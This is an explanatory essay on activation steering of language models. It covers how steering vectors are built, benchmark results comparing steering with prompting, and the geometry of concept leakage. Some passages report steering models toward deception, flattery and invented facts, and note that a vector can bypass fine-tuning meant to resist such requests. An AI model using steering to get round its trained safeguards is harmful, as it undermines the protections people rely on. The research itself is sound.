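# Precise control of concepts inside language models: new training methods or more scale?

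## What it means to control a concept inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, appends it to the passage and runs the network again. People mostly control the output by putting instructions in the prompt or training the network further on examples of what they want. Researchers have also worked on changing the numbers inside the network while it produces text, so that a chosen concept shows up more or less in the output. A concept here is a topic, style or trait that a person can recognise and a model's internal state can represent, such as Paris, formal tone or a habit of flattery.

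Braun (2025), in the Tübingen master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists the usual problems with steering vectors: the size of their effect varies from prompt to prompt, they sometimes have the opposite of the intended effect, and applying them too strongly degrades the text. One view is that these problems come from how developers train models and the tools for controlling them. The other is that the problems will shrink as models get more parameters and more data. Both views are vague because "scale", "training" and "precise" can each mean several things.

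### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

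*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of how the layers communicate. Each layer takes in the current vector at a position, computes something from it, and adds the result back. This running vector, called the residual stream, equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. The stream does no computing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Its width, d, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

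After the last layer, the model uses the vector's final state, h, to predict the next token. Each token y in the vocabulary has its own learned vector W_y, and the score of y is the dot product h · W_y, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries (notation from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). Higher scores become higher probabilities, so changing h changes what the model is likely to write next.

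### Concepts as directions

Most attempts to control concepts assume that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors. In a famous early example using vectors for single words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if there were one direction for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the general form. If two concepts have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the internal state is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The direction determines which concept is present, and the distance along it determines how strongly.

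Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, and few of them need it to hold exactly. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, rely on a weaker claim, that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to have predictable effects. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) discusses two separate assumptions. The first, linearity, explains why adding a concept's direction should influence the output at all. The second, that unrelated concepts lie at right angles to one another, would make the addition free of side effects, but it could be false even if linearity holds.

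There is good reason to expect them to fail. A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. A model can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that partly overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, so when one concept is active, the concepts that overlap with it look slightly active too. Superposition can still work well if concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few of the many thousands occur in any given stretch of text, because concepts that seldom occur together seldom interfere.

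### The steering equation

Steering means changing a model's internal activations while it generates text, so as to raise or lower a concept in the output. The simplest version adds one fixed vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at some token, v is the steering vector for the concept, and α sets the steering strength. A negative α reduces the concept's influence. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so setting α to zero removes its effect. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and prompting changes only the input.

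The commonest way to obtain v is the difference in means. Collect texts that show the concept and texts that do not, run both through the model, record the activations at the chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average of h over texts with the concept) − (average of h over texts without it)

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses 144 training examples per concept, half positive and half negative. Another language model writes the positive examples by working the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The negative examples are the tested model's answers when the prompt doesn't mention the concept. The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two sets share, but it also keeps any other difference between them. If every text about Paris is also travel writing, v will point partly towards travel writing.

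For example, suppose a model has d = 3. Two texts about Paris give the activations (3, 2, 2) and (5, 2, 4), and two texts about other things give (1, 0, 1) and (3, 2, 1). The averages are (4, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 1), and their difference is (2, 1, 2). Dividing by its length, 3, gives the unit vector v = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Suppose the model's state while writing is h = (1, 2, 2), which also has length 3. A push half as long as h, α = 1.5, adds (1, 0.5, 1) and gives h' = (2, 2.5, 3).

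If this is the last layer, the effect on the next word is easy to compute. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "Eiffel" with the vector (1, 0, 1) and "bridge" with the vector (−1, 2, 0). Before steering, both score 3, so each has a probability of 50%. Afterwards "Eiffel" scores 5 and "bridge" still scores 3, which raises the probability of "Eiffel" to about 88%. Steering also has unintended effects on concepts that overlap with v. A concept along the third coordinate, say French-language text, goes from 2 to 3, while a concept along (1, 0, −1), at right angles to v, does not change.

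In practice, interventions usually happen well before the last layer, and the remaining layers then process the altered state in ways that a one-line sum doesn't capture. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which the experimenters take the vector v at layer 40, halfway through the network, and add αv at every token position. They always pick the most probable next token, so that α alone accounts for any difference between outputs, and use a run at α = 0 as the control. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) cautions that although one vector can be used in many contexts, its effect on the output depends on the state it is added to and on how the later layers process the sum.

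α means little by itself because the length of activation vectors varies between models. In the example, 1.5 was half the length of h, but in a model whose activations have length 150 it would be one per cent. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the push as a multiple of the norm, or length, of each token's activation vector, which allows some comparison of steering strength between models. Every steering experiment has to choose a layer and a strength, which together make up the operating point.

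### Four tests of precision

We need to define "precise" before we can say what improves it. Four requirements seem to cover what people want, and an intervention can meet some without meeting others.

*The concept appears.* The steered answer has to show more of the concept than the model's ordinary answer would, because some prompts already call for the concept. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives the example of steering towards a formal, academic tone when the user has asked for a summary of an academic paper, which the model would write in that tone without steering.

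*The rest of the answer is unharmed.* A large enough push towards Paris can make a model write "Paris" over and over, which meets the previous requirement but makes the answer useless. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) therefore judges steering by whether the answer expresses the concept better while still following the instruction and reading fluently. Most benchmarks similarly score both the concept and the quality of the answer, with another language model as the judge. Ostermann and colleagues use "specificity" for the wider property of making a targeted change with little effect on unrelated behaviour. Their standard is stricter than a fluent answer to one prompt because it also covers the model's general abilities.

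*The effect is graded.* Turning α up a little should produce a little more of the concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measures something close to this. For questions with a desired and an undesired answer, it fits a straight line to the gap between the two answers' scores as steering strength changes, and uses the slope as its measure. The slope is a reasonable summary, but it doesn't show whether the effect rises evenly. An effect that rises 0, 1, 2, 3 over four evenly spaced strengths has the same slope as one that goes 0, 0, 2.5, 2.5, but only the first lets a user get a small amount of the concept.

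*The effect holds when the context works against it.* A model's state depends on everything in its context, so a long casual conversation or a prompt designed to defeat the control competes with the steering vector. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this requirement central. It focuses on cases where the most likely next token, given the text so far, differs from the one the controller wants, and it tests against an adversary who can optimise the model's input.

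Steerability generally means how much a concept can be raised or lowered in the output before the text degrades, so it covers both whether the concept appears and whether the rest of the text stays intact. Bhattarai and Alhanai use the word more narrowly, for their slope.

### Three meanings of "scale" and three of "new training"

Scale most often means the number of parameters, the model's adjustable weights. More parameters usually mean a wider residual stream and more layers. Scale can also mean the number of tokens in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Larger models generally train on more text, so small and large models from one family tend to differ in both. Models of similar size can also differ in training tokens. For example, Castillo and colleagues compare their 3-billion-parameter model with one of about the same size trained on more than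 twenty times as many tokens.

Scale can also mean the size of the tool that researchers fit to a finished model, such as the number of examples behind each steering vector or the size of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features, so enlarging the dictionary doesn't change the language model. Castillo and colleagues draw their concepts from an SAE with 65,536 entries, fitted to a 4-billion-parameter model.

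"New training" can also mean several things. At its most modest, it means a better objective for fitting a steering vector to a finished model. One can adjust v step by step until the steered model gives a higher probability to answers that contain the concept, instead of subtracting averages. *AxBench* includes a method of this kind, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) considers objectives based on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the concept and one neutral. Like the difference in means, these methods are post-hoc, meaning they are applied after the model's training is over.

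A more invasive option is to change fine-tuning, the shorter round of training after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and developers could choose the examples or the loss to make concepts easier to control.

The most expensive option is to change pretraining. Castillo and colleagues give the model a control channel, an input separate from the text that the model reads but the text cannot alter. Madsen and colleagues add a concept module, a layer trained with the model that forms predictions from a sum of concept contributions, and supply it with labels for over 33,000 concepts. Anyone with a model's weights can refit a vector, but very few organisations can repeat the pretraining of a large model, so it matters a good deal in practice which of these changes the evidence favours.

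### What each explanation predicts

The argument that training makes concepts hard to control starts with the pretraining objective, which rewards a model only for predicting the next token. If two networks predict equally well, the objective doesn't favor the one in which a person could cleanly change a single concept. Madsen and colleagues argue that training this way creates no interface that ties together the labels, the interventions and the prediction. For instance, a researcher may be able to read a concept off a model's activations even though the model doesn't use that information. Castillo and colleagues object that developers leave control to the last 1% of training tokens or to interventions after training, when the network has already been built for a different purpose.

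Ordinary training may make concepts controllable as a by-product. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out that a layer can pick out a concept in a single step only if the concept lies along a direction, which should push training toward linear representations. It is less clear whether training also tends to keep concepts well separated.

The argument for scale relies on superposition. A wider residual stream has room for more nearly perpendicular directions, so concepts could overlap less, and a model that has seen more text may have learned cleaner concepts. But a larger model may also represent more concepts, and if their number grows as fast as the room for them, they will be just as crowded.

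Each meaning of the two terms makes its own prediction, and each could fail while the others hold.

| Version of the claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters | With the method held fixed, larger models do better on all four tests | Flat or falling results with size, or gains only in how strongly the concept appears |
| More pretraining tokens | At equal size, models with more text are easier to steer precisely | No difference between such models |
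| A larger fitted tool | More examples or a bigger dictionary gives cleaner control of the same model | Gains that stop early while side effects remain |
| A better fitting objective | A retrained vector beats the difference in means on the same model | The two perform alike once each has its best operating point |
| Changed fine-tuning | Control improves with the pretrained base held fixed | Gains that disappear under contrary text |
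| Changed pretraining | A modified model beats an ordinary one of equal size and data, and the gap lasts as both grow | An ordinary model catches up through size or a better vector |

If a better fitting objective worked, it would support "new training" in the modest sense. But it would also show that the concept could already be controlled in the finished model and that researchers had been using poor methods to find out how. That would count against the strong form of the training explanation and weaken the case for changing pretraining.

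Both explanations can also be right. Madsen and colleagues argue for a combination, in which developers build in the structure during training and it then improves as the model grows. To distinguish this combination from either explanation alone, researchers need to compare ordinary and modified models at several sizes, all trained on the same data. They also need to search for the best layer and strength separately in each model, since a single fixed setting could favour one size or design by accident.

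## How precise current steering is

Researchers judge how well steering works by comparing it with simply asking the model for the concept. Wu and colleagues built the AxBench benchmark for this comparison. They used two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with roughly 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and intervened at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the automatically written labels of an SAE's dictionary. Many of these labels describe narrow things, such as rental services and their equipment.

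For each concept, the researchers drew ten everyday instructions from an existing collection, and the model answered each one at 14 steering strengths, in up to 128 tokens per answer. They used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for that concept, and the answers to the other five counted towards the score. Every steering method therefore had its strength tuned to each concept, but the researchers fixed the layers where it was applied.

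Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for whether the concept appears, whether the answer relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The researchers asked for each score separately because a judge that rated everything at once usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction.

### How one low score sinks the total

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. If C is the concept score, I the instruction score and F the fluency score, then

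O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and O is zero if any of the three is zero. The maximum is 2.

Wu and colleagues show several answers to a request to explain natural selection, where the target concept was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. Gemma-2-9B, when prompted to include the concept, compared natural selection to an artist chiselling a sculpture. The judge gave this answer 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. A weakly steered answer explained natural selection through a playground game and scored 0, 2 and 1. Its ordinary average is 1, but its overall score is 0 because a 0 on any of the three makes the harmonic mean 0. A joyful answer that ignored the question would also get 0.

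A low average can hide a mix of good answers and outright failures. If one answer in six scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.25, about what the difference-in-means method scores on AxBench.

### Prompting first, steering well behind

These are the average overall scores across the four layers.

| Method | What it does | Mean score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction, written by a language model for that concept, before the user's request | 0.894 |
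| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small update to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single direction for both detecting and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the difference of two averages | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Adds a direction from an SAE's dictionary | 0.165 |

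Four other ways of finding a direction scored below 0.13. Prompting scored nearly four times as high as the difference in means. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it edits activations as steering does. Unlike steering, LoReFT trains the edit and can use several directions at once. Its score suggests that steering's weakness comes more from adding one simple vector than from editing activations.

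The same directions were much better at detecting concepts than at producing them. Wu and colleagues measured how often a text containing the concept scores higher along the direction than a text without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference in means reached 0.942, slightly above the 0.929 of a language model that read and rated the text. A linear probe, a classifier trained on the activations, reached 0.940 as a detector but only 0.098 when they used its direction for steering.

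A newer, broader comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two models. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting on either model without also doing more damage overall. The study ran each adjustable method across its range of strengths and measured the side effects at each one, covering fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests. One of the better methods, which learns how strongly to steer at each token, raised the concept score on Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points out of a possible 2, while the side-effect measures fell by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale.

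Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, so it may suit a user who can accept the damage. Yang and colleagues also tried prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The outputs often still expressed the concept, but their relevance and fluency suffered more than in English. The team applied every single-layer intervention at layer 20, and some methods might have worked better at other layers.

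### What happens as the push gets stronger

The trade-off behind these scores depends on steering strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* covers it in the most detail, with 150 concepts, 50 instructions and three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers fitted vectors by difference in means, which they tried at 45 strengths, and by linear probe, which they tried at 18. A judge labelled each of the 1.4 million answers as lacking the concept, successful, or too damaged to address the prompt.

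As steering strength rises, the share of answers without the concept steadily falls, the share of damaged answers steadily rises, and the share of successes climbs and then drops. Success rates are low, between 11% and 23% depending on the model and method. These figures seem to average over the whole range of strengths, including many that nobody would choose, so they understate what a well-tuned vector can do.

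The best strength also varies a great deal between concepts, and somewhat less between prompts. Some concepts go from not appearing at all to ruining the output within a narrow range of strengths, so in practice a user cannot add just a little of them. Others work across a wide range. The researchers trained a classifier on the model's internal states during the first few generated tokens, and it could usually predict which of the three outcomes would follow, even for concepts outside its training set. When they used it to choose strengths for each prompt, they found about 98% of the successes that an exhaustive search found, while generating about 11% as many tokens. Some of the imprecision therefore comes from using one strength for every prompt.

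Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Meta's Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours by adding difference-in-means vectors at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, relevance and coherence. Relevance and coherence fell steadily as steering strength rose. For most behaviours, the behaviour score peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Wu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in their concept score at the earlier layers they tested, but at later layers it mostly kept rising.

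We would expect overall success to rise and then fall as steering strength increases if the concept gets stronger while the answer gets worse. A falling concept score is a more serious limit because extra strength then produces less of what the user asked for. This probably happens because the text breaks down until the judge can no longer find the concept in it.

### Coarse and fine targets

Results also depend on how specific the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tests this with targets at three levels of detail. The coarsest level names a general intention, such as high enthusiasm. The middle level adds a way of expressing it, such as celebratory emphasis. The finest level requires specific text, such as the word "hooray". The benchmark uses the same three levels for personality (from autonomy to the phrase "self-authored") and for features of language (from redundancy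 to the characters "(i.e.,"). Each of the three domains has eight concepts per level, with 70 training questions and 30 test questions per concept.

A judge scored concept, instruction-following and fluency, each from 0 to 4, and the researchers again took their harmonic mean. These results are for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains in the paper's results table.

| Method | Coarse | Middle | Fine |
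|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained on preferred and rejected answers | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

(The paper's text gives 2.76 and 0.07 for the difference in means at the coarse and fine levels, which doesn't quite fit its own table, but the collapse is the same.)

Steering with the difference in means works as well as prompting at the coarse level, but no better than leaving the model alone at the fine level. Stronger steering often didn't help, as the concept score could stay low even while the rest of the answer got worse. The trained vector's score fell less, so part of the drop is due to how researchers fit the vector. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, though the trained vector did worse on them at the fine level.

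The paper suggests that this partly explains prompting's lead on AxBench, where many of the concepts are narrow. That seems plausible, and if it is right, AxBench understates how well steering can handle a broad tone or attitude. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that prompting's advantage is mostly in detail.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* also sorts its concepts into three levels. When steering Gemma-2-2B with the difference in means, the success rate was 12% for low-level concepts such as emojis, upper case or exactly three bullet points. It was 30% for mid-level concepts such as hedging or asking a clarifying question, and 27% for high-level concepts such as writing as a teacher or mentioning physics. Steering worked worst on low-level concepts in all six combinations of model and method.

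Bas and Novak found that steering worked worst on public figures such as Marie Curie, which they class as their most complex targets. These had an average behaviour score of 51.4 with steering, against 89.1 when the same model was prompted to play the part. Stock characters such as pirates scored 67.1 with steering and 88.7 with prompting. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 to 87.9) and for undesirable behaviours such as deception and flattery (71.3 to 69.4). Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to impersonate someone.

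Two studies find low-level targets hardest, while the third finds the most complex targets hardest. Part of the conflict arises because "level" covers several different things. Writing as a teacher and writing as Marie Curie would both count as abstract, but almost any patient explanation sounds like a teacher, while sounding like Marie Curie takes particular facts. "Hooray" is a surface feature, but also a very specific one. In all three studies, the hard targets tend to be those that few possible answers would satisfy. Steering adds the same push at every token, which suits a quality that runs through a whole text, such as warmth. It seems badly suited to placing one word or fact in the right spot, or to stopping after three bullet points.

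This explanation doesn't cover every case. In Bas and Novak's study, steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters, although both features run through the whole text. The mid-level concepts in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* also include precise requirements, such as giving exactly two supporting reasons.

Bas and Novak's ranking of behaviours also depends on whether they use peak or average scores. Style cues and stock characters have higher peak scores than personality traits, but personality traits have the highest reported averages. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both rankings. They tested one layer of one model, and note that other behaviours may respond better at other layers.

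Steering can also score high on the target behaviour while making answers much worse in other ways. Across all of Bas and Novak's trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompting baselines, and 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for both baselines. A personality score of 90.8 therefore doesn't mean that the answers were good.

### How far to trust the judges

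All of these numbers come from language models that grade text. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, three people checked 600 answers, and their agreement with the model judge was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge had only three fairly distinct outcomes to choose from. *MetaSteer* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini with one human rater on 50 outputs and finds an agreement of about 0.70 on a similar scale. This is reasonable support for comparing averages over thousands of answers, but much weaker support for small differences between methods.

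*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large study of language models as judges, finds that a model's rank among judges can shift by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another. So a judge that does well on ordinary chatbot answers may do worse on the odd text that steering produces.

The judge's questions also limit what the scores can show. AxBench's instruction score covers only whether the answer is on topic, so a false account of natural selection could get full marks. The benchmark doesn't measure accuracy or the model's other abilities, and its scale of 0, 1 and 2 is too coarse to show whether the effect is graded. Bas and Novak add that a judge may prefer an exaggerated answer because the trait is easier to spot.

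At least one example printed with AxBench has scores that can't be right. Under strong steering, the model wrote cheerful text about picnics and laughter and never mentioned natural selection. The printed scores are 0 for the concept and 2 for relevance, but they should be the other way around. They exactly match the previous example's scores, so this is probably a copying error, but it is a reason to read some outputs as well as the averages.

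In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples and graded the answers. If it favours text like its own, this should help fine-tuning, which trains Gemma to imitate those examples, more than prompting, which lets Gemma write in its own way. Prompting still won, and it also held up when Yang and colleagues used a different model to write their training examples. The collapse at the finest level in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* is probably the safest finding, because anyone can check whether an answer contains "hooray".

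### Why prompting's lead matters

Prompting and steering use the same weights. If Gemma-2-9B can include a concept in a fluent, relevant answer when asked, it has enough capacity and has learned enough about the concept to do so. At least part of steering's shortfall must then come from the steering method, meaning the vector, the layer where it is added and its fixed strength. This counts against the simplest argument for scale, that steering fails because small models haven't learned the concepts well enough.

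Even prompting averaged only 0.894 out of 2 on AxBench, so some of the shortfall may come from the models, or from concepts that are awkward to work into an unrelated answer. Steering also sometimes beats prompting. Bas and Novak found that it raised scores for hallucination, the invention of facts, by more than 60 points over prompting, possibly because fine-tuning teaches models to resist requests to invent facts and a steering vector bypasses the request.

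Prompting's lead over steering also doesn't show that a better vector exists. A prompt affects every layer, and its effect can vary by token, so the concept can appear only where it fits. A fixed vector can't do this. The model can produce the text a user wants, but there may be no single direction at a single layer that produces it cleanly.

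## Why pushing one concept disturbs others

Because the directions of different concepts overlap, a steering vector can point exactly along its own concept and still change others. Steering can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to overlap, such as when the scores for the next word hardly depend on the direction of the push, or when the concept has no single direction. Model size, data and training would each help with some of these problems more than others.

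### How much a push leaks

Steering adds αv to the residual stream, where v is a unit vector. If w is the unit direction of an unrelated concept, this changes the amount of that concept, measured along w, by α(v · w), where v · w is the cosine of the angle between them. If w points in a random direction, the cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero. Its square averages 1/d, where d is the dimension of the residual stream. This is because, with one axis along v, the squared cosine is one of w's d squared coordinates, which add up to 1 and by symmetry all have the same average.

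The push therefore changes each unrelated concept by a squared amount of α²/d on average, and N unrelated concepts by a total of about

α²N/d

With N = 10,000, the squared changes in the other concepts add up to about 4.3α² in a model of width 2,304, such as Gemma-2-2B, and about 1.2α² in a model of width 8,192. The target concept's squared change is α², so the total for the other concepts is more than four times as large in the narrower model.

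Each unrelated concept typically moves only a little, by α/√d, which is about 2% of the push at width 2,304 and 1% at width 8,192. The worst affected of the 10,000 would move by roughly 8% and 4%, respectively. The 10,000 is only an illustration, and the true number could be much larger. The SAE that Castillo and colleagues used has 65,536 entries, and with that many random directions the total squared leakage at width 2,304 would be about 28α².

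Training could make the directions overlap less than random ones would, but only to a limited extent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit. If N unit directions share d dimensions and N is larger than d, the squared overlaps (dot products) between all pairs, counting each pair twice, sum to at least N(N − d)/d. The proof uses the N-by-N table of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to N, and so do its eigenvalues, of which at most d are non-zero. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of all the entries. That sum is smallest when d eigenvalues each equal N/d, which gives N²/d. Subtracting the diagonal's share, N, leaves N(N − d)/d.

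Per concept, this comes to N/d − 1, compared with about N/d for random directions. The best possible arrangement therefore reduces total leakage by about α² at any width, from 4.3α² to 3.3α² at width 2,304 and from 1.2α² to 0.2α² at width 8,192.

These are averages, and a model can protect some concepts at the expense of others. In a simplified model that Shi and colleagues describe, training gives each of the most important features its own dimension, makes a middle group share dimensions, and drops the rest. A new training objective couldn't remove overlap from a crowded model, but it could determine which concepts the overlap affects. This is one reason to train concept modules with a penalty on overlap.

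Leakage also depends on how the model reads a concept. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction that represents a concept from the direction along which a probe or a later layer reads it. In their example, the directions that represent "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the direction for reading "happy" is at right angles to the one that represents "cat", so pushing along "cat" doesn't change the reading of "happy". This can work perfectly for a few concepts, but not for a crowded model. If each concept must register at full strength, a similar argument, applied to the table of reading directions against representing directions, gives the same minimum leakage as before. The distinction may also explain why linear probes detected concepts so well on AxBench but steered so badly, since fitting a probe finds a direction for reading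 the concept, which need not be the one that represents it.

Garg and colleagues calculate that if at most k concepts are active at once, a width that grows with k² log N is enough to read all N concepts approximately, so N can grow exponentially with width. Later layers can also filter out some of the interference between concepts. Shi and colleagues give the example of three concepts at 120° to one another in a plane. Activating one lowers the readings of the other two by half as much, and setting negative readings to zero removes this error. But if all three are equally active, they sum to zero, so the state is identical to one with no active concepts.

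A strong push probably disrupts such filters because it shifts thousands of readings at once. We would then expect small pushes to do little damage and large ones a lot, which is roughly what the steering experiments found.

### Whether a wider model leaks less

The formula α²N/d supports the argument for scale if the number of concepts stays the same, since going from width 2,304 to 8,192 then divides the leakage by 3.6. But if the wider model represents 3.6 times as many concepts, about 35,600, the leakage is 4.3α² again. A larger model trained on more text probably does make finer distinctions, and by Garg and colleagues' result it would have plenty of room for them.

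Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested the part of the argument about width. They trained small networks to compress up to 10,240 features into m dimensions and then reconstruct them, varying m while keeping the number of features fixed. When the networks represented all the features with overlap, the reconstruction error fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, whether the features were about equally common or some were much rarer than others.

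They then examined four families of real language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and measured the overlaps between the vectors W_y that score the tokens. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the prediction error that depends on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04).

This is good evidence that width reduces overlap among a fixed set of directions. It doesn't show that concepts such as formal tone overlap less in wider models, because the number of concepts might grow with width, while the vocabulary doesn't. Random directions would also have squared overlaps of 1/m, so the trend in real models could come from geometry alone. And the error is in predicting text, so it could fall without steering becoming more precise.

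Widening a model also adds parameters quickly. Liu and colleagues estimate from DeepMind's Chinchilla models that parameter count grows as width to the power 2.52, so a 3.6-fold increase in width takes roughly 25 times as many parameters. They add that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth, which does not increase d.

Some overlap may remain in wide models because it is useful. Shi and colleagues describe simplified models in which features that often occur together form clusters, and their overlap helps the network reconstruct them. Pushing a model towards Paris may well move it towards France for a similar reason. Fitting the steering vector on more examples wouldn't help, since the overlap is in the model.

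### Concepts that are present but not aligned with the output

Steering also fails if the push hardly changes the scores of the words that express the concept relative to the scores of other words. In the two-word vocabulary from the first section, pushing along (1, 1, 0) raises the scores of both "Eiffel", whose vector is (1, 0, 1), and "bridge", whose vector is (−1, 2, 0), by 1. The probabilities therefore stay at 50% each, however strong the push.

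Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measures this kind of alignment. The method takes the model's state at an intermediate layer and applies the final scoring step to it directly, skipping the layers in between. Linear accessibility, written A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the correct next token then gets the highest score. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the correct token is "France". A companion measure, A_mlp, is the same share after a small trained network has adjusted the state, so it also picks up information that the scoring step can't use directly. Together they define three regimes:

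- If A_mlp is low, the layer doesn't represent the concept yet, and no steering method should work there.
- If A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the concept is present but not aligned with the output, and the difference in means should fail.
- If A_lin is high, the difference in means should work.

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, Billa tested arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies. A_lin was zero for all of them up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Much of the information was present earlier, and for sequences such as the days of the week, A_mlp was already 0.91 at layer 5. Geography never became well aligned. Its best A_mlp was 1.00, but its best A_lin was only 0.28. A trained classifier could pick out the target with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but its accuracy did not predict where steering would work. For sequences, steering at the classifier's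 best layer raised the probability of the target token by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best steering layer.

To compare concepts fairly, Billa built pairs of opposed answers, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, with matching prompt templates. The experiments covered 23 or 24 pairs in each of five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The highest A_lin at any layer had a rank correlation of +0.86 to +0.91 with the largest gain in the target token's probability.

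Part of that correlation comes from concepts that score about zero on both measures. Among concepts with a peak A_lin above 0.1, the correlation drops to about +0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stays between +0.84 and +0.93 in the other three models. Billa attributes the difference to model size, but the smallest model, Qwen-1.5B, has the highest correlation, and each figure is based on only 9 to 14 concepts. Across tasks with varied formats, the correlation was only +0.18 and not statistically significant.

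A moderate A_lin doesn't guarantee successful steering either. The concept of odd versus even numbers had an A_lin of 0.27 in Gemma-2-2B, but steering had almost no effect. The token "odd" ranked below 13,000th among the tokens that the steering vector promoted.

Alignment also seems to reduce the side effects of steering. Billa measured damage as the change in the model's next-token probabilities on 50 unrelated prompts. Steering had a larger effect for the same damage on concepts with a higher A_lin, with correlations of +0.63 to +0.65 in three models. In Gemma-2-2B, damage had a +0.96 correlation with the length of the steering vector, as expected from the leakage calculation. So steering a poorly aligned concept probably does more damage because it takes a longer vector to get the same effect.

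All of these concepts have one-token answers, so the regimes may not carry over to broader traits. Steering Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris did nothing at layer 13, but at layer 22 the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". However, Bas and Novak shifted personality traits from layer 15 of a 32-layer model, and Billa found that a middle layer worked for refusal in a small Llama model. The later layers can evidently turn some directions into words even when the scoring step can't decode them directly.

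A larger model might help with alignment. In the Pythia family, the number of steerable concepts rose with size before levelling off. More pretraining data might help too, because A_lin was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly and at most 0.17 on those it got wrong. But the same concepts tend to be hard to steer in every model. A_lin in Qwen-1.5B predicted steering success in Llama-8B (correlation +0.85), which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the concept itself or from the kind of text all these models are trained on.

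Changing the training objective could address the problem most directly, because next-token prediction does nothing to align a concept with the output before the last layer.

### When one direction doesn't fit every input

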